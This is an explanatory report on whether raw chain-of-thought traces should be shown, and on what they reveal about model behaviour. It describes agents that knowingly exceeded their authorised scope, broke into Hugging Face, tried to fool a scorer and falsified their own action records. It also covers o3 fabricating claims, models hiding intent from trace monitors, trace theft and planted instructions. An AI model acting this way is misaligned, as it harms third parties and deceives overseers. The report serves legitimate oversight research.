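Some errors are much harder to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's verdict, with an explanation, on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. The researchers took sound explanations by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, and edited most of them to introduce an error.

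People noticed 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the omissions, in which the researchers had removed a necessary premise or step. Even that figure slightly overstates their ability to spot omissions, because they also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Omissions were the most common kind of error when Park and colleagues examined unedited explanations from six models.

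Errors that people missed had almost no effect on their trust. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12, close to the 3.23 from people who had read a sound explanation. People who noticed an error rated it at 1.99. People who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the system more and find fewer errors. This doesn't show that agreement made them careless, since noticing an error could equally have led people to disagree.

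People also reported errors less often when explanations used confident language such as "definitely" (40.5% of explanations) than when they used hedged language such as "might" and "perhaps" (50.4%). Their stated trust hardly changed, so researchers who only asked users how much they trusted the model would have missed the harm done by confident wording.

These were moral judgments and edited explanations, so the percentages may not apply to raw traces. Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state. But the findings raise a concern about reasoning summaries, which leave out steps by design and can leave out doubts too. If a summary dropped the forum agent's "Probably exact", readers would lose the hedge that might have alerted them. Park and colleagues did not test whether such omissions cause people to miss more errors when they read a company's summary instead of the trace.

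### Raw traces against summaries

Raw traces avoid the omissions of summaries, but their length makes them hard to read. Felder and colleagues compared R1's raw text with two layouts that divided it into phases, such as a first solution and later checks, with a short summary of each. Participants could click through to the original lines. One participant compared the raw text to "a book without chapters", and another admitted to giving up on reading such traces.

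The layouts helped people understand what the model had done. Two researchers, who did not know which display each person had used, scored participants' descriptions of the model's strategy from 0 to 2. The median was 1.5 with either layout and 1.0 with the raw text. People also found the task easier with the layouts, although they were not significantly faster. Of the 18 participants, 17 preferred one of the layouts to the raw text. But the raw text fell between the two layouts when people had to identify the point at which the model became confident. Thirteen people did so correctly with one layout, 11 with the raw text and 8 with the other layout.

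None of this shows that people judged answers better, because nearly everyone judged them correctly with every display. Some participants became more doubtful when they noticed repeated checks and hesitation in the reasoning, but most said that understanding the process made them more confident. That extra confidence would have been a problem if the answer had been wrong.

Of these four studies, only the exam experiment compared a raw trace with a summary on answers that people found hard to judge. Trace readers judged correctly 60.5% of the time and summary readers 57.5%, a difference of six judgments in 200. The trace group accepted more of the correct answers (75.0% against 66.0%) and slightly more of the wrong ones (54.0% against 51.0%). The paper does not test these differences, and the two groups' margins of error overlap on all three measures. So none of the four studies shows whether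 a raw trace is better than a summary for deciding when to trust an answer. The exam experiment was too small to detect a modest advantage, and its summaries came from a small model instructed to be very concise, which may make them worse than the summaries companies provide.

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against the answer, which V3 wrote from the question and R1's answer alone, without the trace. A customer of any closed model could get such arguments by giving a question and its answer to a second model. If the London customer did this with her request and the assistant's £40 reply, the second model might well list the ambiguous date among the reasons for doubt, but she could not learn from it which date the assistant had used.

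## What can independent safety researchers learn from raw traces?

Safety researchers usually want to know how a model tends to behave, and they can compare hundreds of runs to find out. A trace that would mislead a user judging a single answer may therefore still be useful in research. But most independent researchers, who work outside the model company, see no more of a closed model than any other customer.

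### Questions that need the trace

A lot of safety research needs only a model's answers. Anyone with an account can measure how often a model invents a source or refuses a harmless request. Researchers need to see the reasoning to study other questions, the most basic of which is whether that reasoning is faithful.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification. It may need the extra computation from writing more text, although the words don't reflect that computation. Or it may encode information in its choice of words that an ordinary reader would not notice.

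No single test catches all three. To look for justification after the fact, a researcher adds something to the prompt that changes the model's answer and checks whether the trace mentions it. To find out whether the words matter, the researcher alters the trace and checks whether the model performs worse. To look for hidden content, the researcher rewords the trace without changing its apparent meaning and again checks whether performance drops. The first test only requires being able to read the trace. The other two require feeding an edited trace back to the model, which customers can't do if they have the trace only as an encrypted block.

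Researchers need both a company's summary and the trace it came from to find out what the summary leaves out. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a summary may drop doubts and corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The warning is plausible but untested, since the paper's experiments used open-weight models and did not examine any provider's summaries.

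Researchers also want to know whether a model reasons about being tested. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test can give the same answer as one that would have behaved well anyway. A remark in the trace such as "this looks like an evaluation" might reveal the difference. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that the evaluator Apollo Research found awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. If the figure is right, tests that ignore this awareness could overstate how well the model behaves in ordinary use. The remark alone wouldn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. To show that, a researcher would have to remove whatever gave the test away and run it again.

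Finally, when an agent does harm, its action log shows what it did but often doesn't show why. The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, described below, is the fullest public example of outsiders using traces to find out why an agent did harm.

### The hint experiment and later results

In April 2025 Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a widely cited test of faithfulness. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they inferred that it had used the hint and checked whether its trace disclosed this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

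Outsiders could read the full traces of both models, so they could have repeated the experiment. They could not do the same with Anthropic's current models, because if a summary didn't mention the hint, they wouldn't know whether the model or the summariser had left it out.

Both models are now old, and later results are mixed. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, still report unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in the more powerful models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra suggested that in some scenarios its traces were less faithful than an earlier model's. The companies measure faithfulness differently, and no leading company publishes tests for all three kinds of failure, so nobody can use these results to rank their models.

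Outside researchers have done some work on closed models. In "A positive case for faithfulness", Mayne and colleagues evaluated 18 frontier models and argued that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. The result is encouraging, but it concerns explanations that any customer can ask for, and it doesn't show what the hidden traces contain.

### Can models shape their traces on instruction?

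A model may leave a hint out of its trace without meaning to. It would be more worrying if models could write misleading traces on purpose. In the CoT-Control study, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (March 2026), Yueh-Han and colleagues tested how far models can shape their traces when told to, and found that they struggled. This was reassuring, since a model that can't reshape its trace on instruction is unlikely to manage it for its own purposes.

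Some of the newest models have weakened that reassurance. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's control over its trace was "substantially higher" than that of two earlier models. Anthropic reported a slight increase for Claude Mythos 5.1, using the prompt that worked best. Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for trace length.

Davies and Bearman, who collected these results, stress that a model that can control its trace may not do so. It would have to choose to obscure its reasoning and still complete its task. They nevertheless think the ability is probably a precondition for deliberate concealment, and want companies to keep reporting it. All three results come from companies testing their own models. An outsider who gave a closed model the same instructions would see only a summary and couldn't tell whether the model had followed them in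 its raw trace.

### How much an unfaithful trace is worth

A model's traces can be useful to researchers even if it leaves out the hint three times in four. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on the safety uses of traces, gives cases in which they have already helped. Models that exploited flaws in their training rewards, manipulated data or followed instructions planted by an attacker often stated this openly in their reasoning. Traces have also helped researchers notice faults in their own evaluations.

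The objection and the reply are compatible, because an admission in a trace is much stronger evidence than an omission. Suppose a model uses a hint in 20 of 100 runs, mentions it in a quarter of those, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and never claims to have used a hint it ignored. Five traces then mention the hint, and a researcher can rely on all five. The other 95 don't mention it, but the model used it in 15 of them. Seeing no mention of the hint therefore lowers the probability that the model used it only from 20% to about 16%.

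Having many runs helps too. If each run in which the model used the hint had an independent 25% chance of mentioning it, ten such runs would include at least one mention 94% of the time. A researcher can therefore learn a lot about whether a model ever does something from traces that usually leave it out, though these traces are much less useful for deciding whether to stop one particular run. More runs don't help if the omissions are systematic, for instance if the model never mentions hints of a certain kind.

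The hint experiment may also be an unusually hard case for traces. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out a complicated plan to carry it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that monitoring could keep working on tasks that difficult even if models lost the habit of reasoning openly. It concedes that nobody knows how much monitoring has succeeded because models needed to write out their reasoning and how much because they tended to, and that future models may have incentives to hide their reasoning.

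### What traces showed about the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders work at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents left for one another on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

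Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of data, the flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimated that about 30 to 40% of the targets could not be broken into that way. Within four hours, the agents had a general method of cheating, which was to work out how the benchmark generated its flags, according to Greenblatt's short summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

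The attack is puzzling from the agents' actions alone, because they already had the answers. Their reasoning shows that they believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check, and the agents could have submitted the flags they had. The messages on the board also mentioned the supposed check, but in shorthand that was much harder to follow than the traces.

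This changes the account of the motive. The Decoder, a technology news site, had earlier summarised OpenAI's report as agents breaking in to steal solutions to a benchmark. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found these reasons in their traces:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts, from a private dataset | 89 |
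| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. In METR's analysis, the main reason was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60% of agents and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. So the earlier account described a real motive, but probably not the main one. METR used an AI agent to do the sorting and did not have time to inspect it closely, so small differences between the rows mean little.

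The traces also showed that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched 10 to 30 transcripts for an agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and found none. An action log would look much the same if the agents had misunderstood the rules, in which case clearer rules might have stopped them. Clearer rules would do little to stop agents that already knew they were breaking them.

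Some agents deliberately risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." From the actions alone, such a failure might look like an accident. METR also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, none of which did so. Without the reasoning, the investigators could have seen that no agent alerted a human, but not that hardly any had considered it.

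In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified part of even the record of their actions. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST", and in its next piece of reasoning the agent expressed excitement that the trick had worked. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind and could not rule out subtler ones. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it.

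### What METR could not establish

METR's least certain findings are about what the agents did not write. It found very little reasoning about deceiving humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer, and the clearest examples were things like a bland description attached to malicious code. As in the hint example, the absence of something from a trace is weak evidence that it didn't happen. METR also warned that its searches could have missed stronger cases.

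The agents' stated motives could also be partly rationalisation. METR noticed that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them and only broadly hoped to find something worth sharing. The investigators were told that the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases. This might explain why the agents joined in so readily, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose.

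One way to test the motive would be to tell a new set of agents that the scorer checks only the flag, and see whether they still look for the scorer's code. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they replayed failed programming runs with one false belief corrected, which they could do because they used open-weight models. METR couldn't run this test because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI model that the company had since deactivated and closed even to its own researchers.

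Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reading agents made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The traces were sometimes hard to understand, and METR marked some of its paraphrases as uncertain.

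OpenAI chose the transcripts, which could have skewed the findings. At first it supplied about 285 that matched signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196, found through a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its writer. It concluded that agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although most transcripts were missing a small part of the run.

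Other researchers can't check METR's reading of the traces in the same way. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 raw excerpts, so the report paraphrases many others, and readers have to rely on the investigators' judgment for those.

### When outsiders had to guess

In April 2025 the nonprofit research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it often claimed to have done things it could not have done, such as running code on a laptop. When users questioned these claims, it tended to defend them with more fabrications.

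Transluce could establish this behaviour from o3's answers, but without access to the hidden reasoning it could only suggest causes. The model may have made up plausible accounts of how it had reached a result because it could not see its own reasoning from earlier in the conversation. Training might also have rewarded confident claims that nobody checked, or the model might have been imitating what a human programmer would say.

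These explanations call for different remedies. If the cause was missing reasoning, returning it to the model might help. If the cause was training, the company would have to change what it rewarded. A line in the trace such as "I have no tool for this, but I'll say I ran it" would suggest that the model knew its claim was false. As with the hints, the absence of such a line would be only weak evidence that it didn't. But a few such admissions across many conversations could have helped Transluce decide which explanation to test first.

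### Can a monitor use a summary instead?

Much safety research now concerns monitors, which are usually language models that read another model's work and flag problems. Companies compare monitors that see only actions with monitors that also see the reasoning. Davies and Bearman recommend testing with actions alone, with the trace alone and with everything, and report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some comparison of this kind. But outsiders most need to know how much worse a monitor performs when it reads the company's summary instead of the trace.

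No published study appears to have measured this for harmful behaviour. The closest study, by Algaba and colleagues, examined how much summaries and traces help a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with the reader's strength and whether it could see the prompt, according to a one-sentence description in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). Whether a summary is enough might therefore depend on which monitor reads it.

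In one episode METR investigated, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged its account "substantially misleading". A second analysis agent reviewed the behaviour and suggested that the first account might have made it sound too worrying. METR could correct both agents because it had the transcript. This is a single case, and the analysis agents were not writing summaries for display, but a researcher given only the first write-up would have missed that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

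A model company could easily run the missing experiment by giving one monitor the raw traces and another the summaries of the same runs, then comparing how many harmful runs each caught at the same false-alarm rate. Outsiders could try this with an open-weight model and summaries they wrote themselves, but they would not know whether the result held for a company's summariser.

### Who can check a claim about monitorability?

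OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The admission is credible because OpenAI had little to gain from it. Outsiders have less reason to trust good news, such as Anthropic's finding that unfaithful reasoning is becoming rarer in its more powerful models. Customers can't check either claim.

Davies and Bearman chose five indicators they consider important, including whether traces are legible and how often monitors miss harmful behaviour, and checked which ones OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose. Each indicator had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. The companies mostly relied on private tests with their own settings, so differences between published scores may reflect the tests more than the models. Third parties can't reproduce the scores without the traces.

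A few independent organisations could check raw traces, but for now they need each company's agreement. In a pilot risk assessment in early 2026, participating companies gave METR access to internal models and their raw traces. METR has also developed its own benchmark for monitorability. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent researchers to investigate the causes of serious incidents, or at least to review the companies' investigations.

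Traces might not be enough even for these evaluators. If a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, its traces could look as clear as before but reveal less. Davies and Bearman therefore want evaluators to also see the relevant details of a model's architecture, so they can judge whether the model still needs the trace to solve hard problems.

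## Does showing raw traces make models less safe or harder to monitor?

Outside evaluators want raw traces because a trace can reveal what a model is about to do. OpenAI also valued traces for monitoring, but when it released o1 in September 2024, it justified hiding them because it feared that showing them would make them less useful for that purpose. Companies also worry that traces contain dangerous or private material.

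### OpenAI's argument in five steps

OpenAI made its case in two paragraphs of the o1 announcement. With one missing step filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. A company that reads a model's trace may catch behaviour that the answer conceals, such as an attempt to manipulate the user.
2. This works only if the model can write its reasoning freely, so the company must not train the trace to follow content policies or please users.
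3. A trace without that training may contain objectionable text.
4. If users saw this text, their reactions would push the company to train the trace to look better, which would ruin it for monitoring.
5. The company should therefore hide the trace and show a summary.

OpenAI left out the fourth step, writing only that it did not want to make "an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users". Taken alone, that is a reason to spare users unpleasant text, but it has no bearing on monitoring, since a company can monitor a trace just as well when its customers can read it too. Only the fourth step connects showing a trace to monitoring it, and most of the dispute is about whether that step is true.

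OpenAI also gave user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the trace, without saying how much each reason mattered. It acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

Critics objected that showing a trace and training on it are separate decisions. A company can show traces to users without changing its training rewards in response to their complaints. It can also filter unacceptable passages from the display without penalising the model for writing them.

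The reply is that a company under commercial pressure would not keep the two separate for long. User ratings could mix them by accident. Suppose the travel assistant calls a customer "confused about her own dates" in its trace, and she gives the conversation a thumbs-down although the answer was fine. If the company trains on ratings, it will be rewarding politer reasoning even though no grader read the trace. The company could discard ratings from conversations in which the user opened the trace, though it would lose some data. It would find it harder to resist large customers who threatened to leave. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* says that customer preferences and regulation might lead developers to train away the appearance of harmful intent.

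Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) raised another possibility, which the company called much more speculative. Models might learn during training that their thoughts will be displayed, and then think less predictably or deliberately hide some thoughts. Display itself would cause this harm, but Anthropic offered no evidence that it happens.

### What training does to traces

The first two steps have held up well. In 2024 OpenAI described trace monitoring as something it might do in the future. It now calls trace monitoring a practical safeguard and uses it on its internal agents and to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading traces can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

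There is also good evidence that training can make a trace less reliable for monitoring. Models that cheat often write in the trace that they intend to, but OpenAI found that strong supervision applied directly to the trace could teach them to hide the intention and keep misbehaving. A later experiment found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. After being trained against a monitor that read its trace, the model cheated at close to the maximum rate while the monitor flagged almost nothing. The same happened on tasks outside the training. The published graphs show the clearest of four runs, so the effect may not always be that strong.

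A company can also change the trace without grading it, by grading only the final output. Safety researchers call this spillover. In toy experiments, researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated. Mentions of the cheating also disappeared from its reasoning, although that information was relevant to completing the task.

Training a model to sound harmless in its answers may also teach it to sound harmless in its reasoning. This spillover weakens the case for hiding traces, because every company trains its models' answers, so it can happen whether or not customers can read the traces. Researchers have suggested technical remedies, such as giving the model separate vocabularies for reasoning and answering.

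### Hidden traces that companies graded by accident

Hiding traces has not always kept them free of training pressure. In 2026 it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had both accidentally let graders see hidden traces during reinforcement learning. These graders were language models that read and scored training attempts, and the scores helped determine the reward.

OpenAI built a system to detect the problem, scanned its earlier training runs and disclosed the results in May 2026. The fullest list of affected models is second-hand, from *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community site Skool. According to the post, OpenAI's policy forbade grading traces, and GPT-5.5 was not affected. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought) describes the Anthropic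 cases.

| Models | Share of training attempts in which a grader could see the trace |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1 to 5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 to 5.4 mini | Relatively small, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6, in a separate and earlier error | Under 0.01%, mostly near the end of training |

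Anthropic had also exposed the traces of Claude Opus 4, apparently because avoiding this wasn't a clear priority for its staff. Technical errors and poor communication caused the problem. User complaints about the reasoning can't have caused it, because customers couldn't see the raw traces of any of these models. Redwood Research estimated that a few hours of work would have uncovered the larger Anthropic error. If the error affected 8% of attempts, a random check of 100 attempts would miss it only about once in 4,000 checks.

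Outsiders had no way to notice this. In the same article, published before OpenAI made its own disclosure, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of this kind of training.

### How much damage the grading did

OpenAI concluded that the grading probably didn't substantially affect how well people could monitor the models. It shared a draft with Redwood Research, which mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

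OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence. First, graders that could see the trace gave much the same scores as graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the trace and had slightly different instructions. Second, OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. The company also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

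This rules out a large effect, but both tests could have missed a small and specific one. Redwood gave a hypothetical example where the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts. The grader marks those attempts down, and the model learns to leave such remarks out. The rest of its reasoning stays the same, so the monitorability score doesn't change. OpenAI's staff told Redwood they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

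Small effects are hard to dismiss because the training is so large. Two graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so OpenAI's comparison could easily have missed a 1% disagreement caused by the trace. If the whole training run used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood supposed for illustration, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI ran further experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than any released model had, and found no change in the traces on the measures it used. Those experiments did not test whether a model stops mentioning bad intentions it already rarely mentions.

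Redwood Research put the chance that the grading had suppressed remarks of this kind at about 3%. It said that, overall, OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It also expected that if a model tried to do something damaging, the trace would reveal it, and thought the grading was more likely to have hidden early signs of bad goals that the model had not yet acted on. Redwood added that OpenAI's evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of choosing what to report, because too much of it rested on information the company had not shared.

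Redwood suspected that the main problem was something other than accidental grading, perhaps spillover or the practice of training new models on the outputs of old ones, which might pass on any bad habits in the old traces. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's models reveal significantly less of their reasoning in their traces than OpenAI's do. He thought the main cause was that Claude doesn't clearly distinguish its thinking from its answer, so training on the answer also affects the thinking.

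These cases show that a company can hide a trace and still fail to protect it. They don't refute the fourth step, since displaying the traces might have added further pressure.

### What happened at companies that showed traces

The fourth step is the prediction that companies that show their traces will clean them up. The best-documented example is DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version of the model, R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style. It then added a reward for keeping to one language, equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. This reward made the model perform slightly worse, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the more readable text.

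DeepSeek also trained R1's traces to be harmless. It rewarded helpfulness based only on the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but for harmlessness it judged the reasoning as well, using a grader trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. This is close to what OpenAI had said a company must never do. But these rewards applied only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

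DeepSeek did not give its plan to show the traces as a reason for any of this, and it might have done the same if the traces had been hidden. Nobody appears to have tested whether the harmlessness reward trained R1 to conceal anything. In Anthropic's hint experiment, R1 disclosed the hints more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The models differ in too many ways for this to show that the reward did no harm, but there is no sign of serious damage.

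Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the counterexample. When Anthropic showed its raw trace to users in February 2025, it said that it had not applied its usual character training, which shapes Claude's tone and personality, to the reasoning. It warned that the text would therefore sound more detached than Claude's answers and that some thoughts would be wrong or half-baked. Other rewards may still have affected the reasoning, since character training is only one part of the process. Anthropic also called the display a research preview and moved to summaries with the next generation of models. Two companies, one that polished its traces and one that mostly didn't, are too few to show how strong the pressure to polish is.

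### Dangerous text behind harmless answers

Companies train models to keep dangerous information out of their answers. If they don't train the trace the same way, so that it stays useful for monitoring, the trace may contain what the answer leaves out. This choice, the second step of OpenAI's argument, therefore creates part of the hazard that the company cites as a reason to hide traces.

In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* described a way, since blocked, to recover the text inside encrypted reasoning blocks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about which cars are easy to steal but to output only advice for car makers. The answer was harmless, but the recovered trace named vulnerable makes and described their weaknesses.

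The abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) quoted in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, makes the stronger claim that hazardous information can appear in the trace even when the visible answer rejects a malicious request. The car test shows that this can happen, but the researchers did not measure how often. The weakness in those cars was also already well known, and a trace about explosives or pathogens would be more serious.

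Developers can protect against misuse by hiding only the harmful parts of a trace. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic encrypted passages that might be harmful, on topics such as child safety, cyber attacks and dangerous weapons. Users saw a message that the rest of the thought process was unavailable. The model could still think about the topic if it needed to, and Anthropic expected to use the encryption rarely. This approach depends on a filter to catch the dangerous passages, and Anthropic did not publish figures on how many the filter missed.

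Anthropic also described a risk that attackers might use the trace to plan better jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. An attacker learns little from a refusal alone, but a trace might show which phrase in the request led the model to refuse, and the attacker could then reword it. Filtering helps less with this risk because such a trace may contain nothing dangerous in itself.

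### Secrets that users could not remove

The same researchers collected 6,708 session logs that people had made public on GitHub and Hugging Face. The logs came from agents running on Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and the researchers recovered 315,320 reasoning blocks from them. They found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to a service.

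The totals appear to include benchmark runs, in which agents handled invented people's details. Real users' sessions contained 126 distinct credentials: 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. They also contained 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 personal email addresses. These counts are approximate, because a language model labelled the items and the researchers could not compare the recovered text with the originals. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but a log can contain many blocks, and 4.9% of the logs leaked at least one real item.

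Requests to clean up a conversation often caused the leak. When a user about to publish a project asked the agent to remove any secrets, the agent reread the history and listed them in its hidden reasoning. In one case, GPT-5.2 Codex restated the API keys that the user needed to delete before putting the code on GitHub. The user could then check every visible line, find no keys and publish the log with the keys still inside the encrypted block.

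Of the 704 private items that the researchers recovered from real users' reasoning blocks, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation, where anyone could read them without an attack. The other 64 appeared only in the hidden reasoning. Users may have deleted some of these from the visible conversation, and others may have come from the model's memory.

Those 64 items support both sides. A company could argue that the items show how much private material traces contain, and that stronger encryption would have kept it safe. But if users had been able to read the traces, they could have deleted the secrets. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* concludes that hiding users' own data from them while leaving it open to theft "provides neither privacy nor security". Readable traces would not have protected careless users, though, because a secret in plain text is even easier to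 steal.

Attackers could also put instructions in hidden text. In one demonstration, the researchers planted an instruction in an encrypted block, and a model that received the block wrote a script that sent the user's presentation to an outside server. A monitor that read only the visible conversation would have found nothing wrong before the script appeared.

The cryptographer Matthew Green had reported the underlying weakness to the companies in May 2026, but by his account they did not acknowledge any security implications. The researchers sent the companies their own findings before publication, and all of them acknowledged the report. The attacks then stopped working. Logs that people had already published may have leaked secrets before the fix. In *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, an article for the Japanese technology site ASCII, Raymond (2026) therefore advised developers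 to check old logs and change any exposed credentials. For future logs, the researchers advise removing the reasoning blocks before sharing if the agent has handled anything private. People can do this without being able to read the blocks, but they need to know that the blocks may contain secrets.

### Showing traces to end users

OpenAI lets anyone who runs its open-weight gpt-oss models see the raw traces, which it intends for analysis and safety research. But its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show the traces to end users, because the text might be harmful or reveal things the developer wants to keep private, such as the rules in the model's instructions.

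For example, the travel company's instructions might allow the assistant to waive the change fee for customers who threaten to cancel. A trace that read "she hasn't threatened to cancel, so charge the £40" would reveal the rule to a customer who saw it. The developer wrote the rule, so this concern justifies hiding traces from the developer's customers but not from the developer. Model companies may add confidential instructions of their own, which would need to be filtered out of the traces developers see.

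Companies also argue that traces confuse people or go unread. Some recovered traces were hard to follow. One by GPT-5 began "We need need comply" and continued in broken fragments. Such text appeared more often in the traces from GPT models than in those from Claude or Gemini. People in the exam experiment found the raw trace helpful least often, and Google says very few Gemini app users read the thoughts.

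The complaints that people don't open traces and that traces confuse them partly cancel out, because people can't be confused by traces they don't open. Both are good reasons to hide traces until someone asks for them. Anthropic already returns a summary on request, and a similar setting could return the raw text.

A summary is easier to read, but it may misrepresent the reasoning. When the researchers compared summaries with recovered traces, they found a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, though they gave no rate. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 was solving a geometry problem from a 2025 mathematics exam. The summary described a careful derivation from the lengths of the sides, but the recovered trace began, "This is a known AIME problem. Answer 60." The answer was correct, but a customer who read only the summary would have believed that the model had derived it before stating it.

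## How much do raw traces help others copy a model?

When OpenAI hid o1's traces in 2024, it cited competitive advantage but did not say how much a competitor could gain by reading them. In November 2026 it published an internal study of that question. A model trained on exact traces usually did better at first than one trained on what customers normally see, but after further training it reportedly kept its lead only in some conditions. Other research suggests that a competitor can get much of the benefit of raw traces without seeing them.

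### How a student model learns from a trace

To distil a model, a copier saves the teacher's responses to many requests and trains the student to write the same text. At each point the student has the request and the teacher's text so far, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's actual next token more probable. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss:

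L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, the y's are the tokens of the teacher's trace followed by those of its answer, and p_θ is the probability that a student with parameters θ assigns to a token. The teacher's next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student assigns it a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if the probability is 90%.

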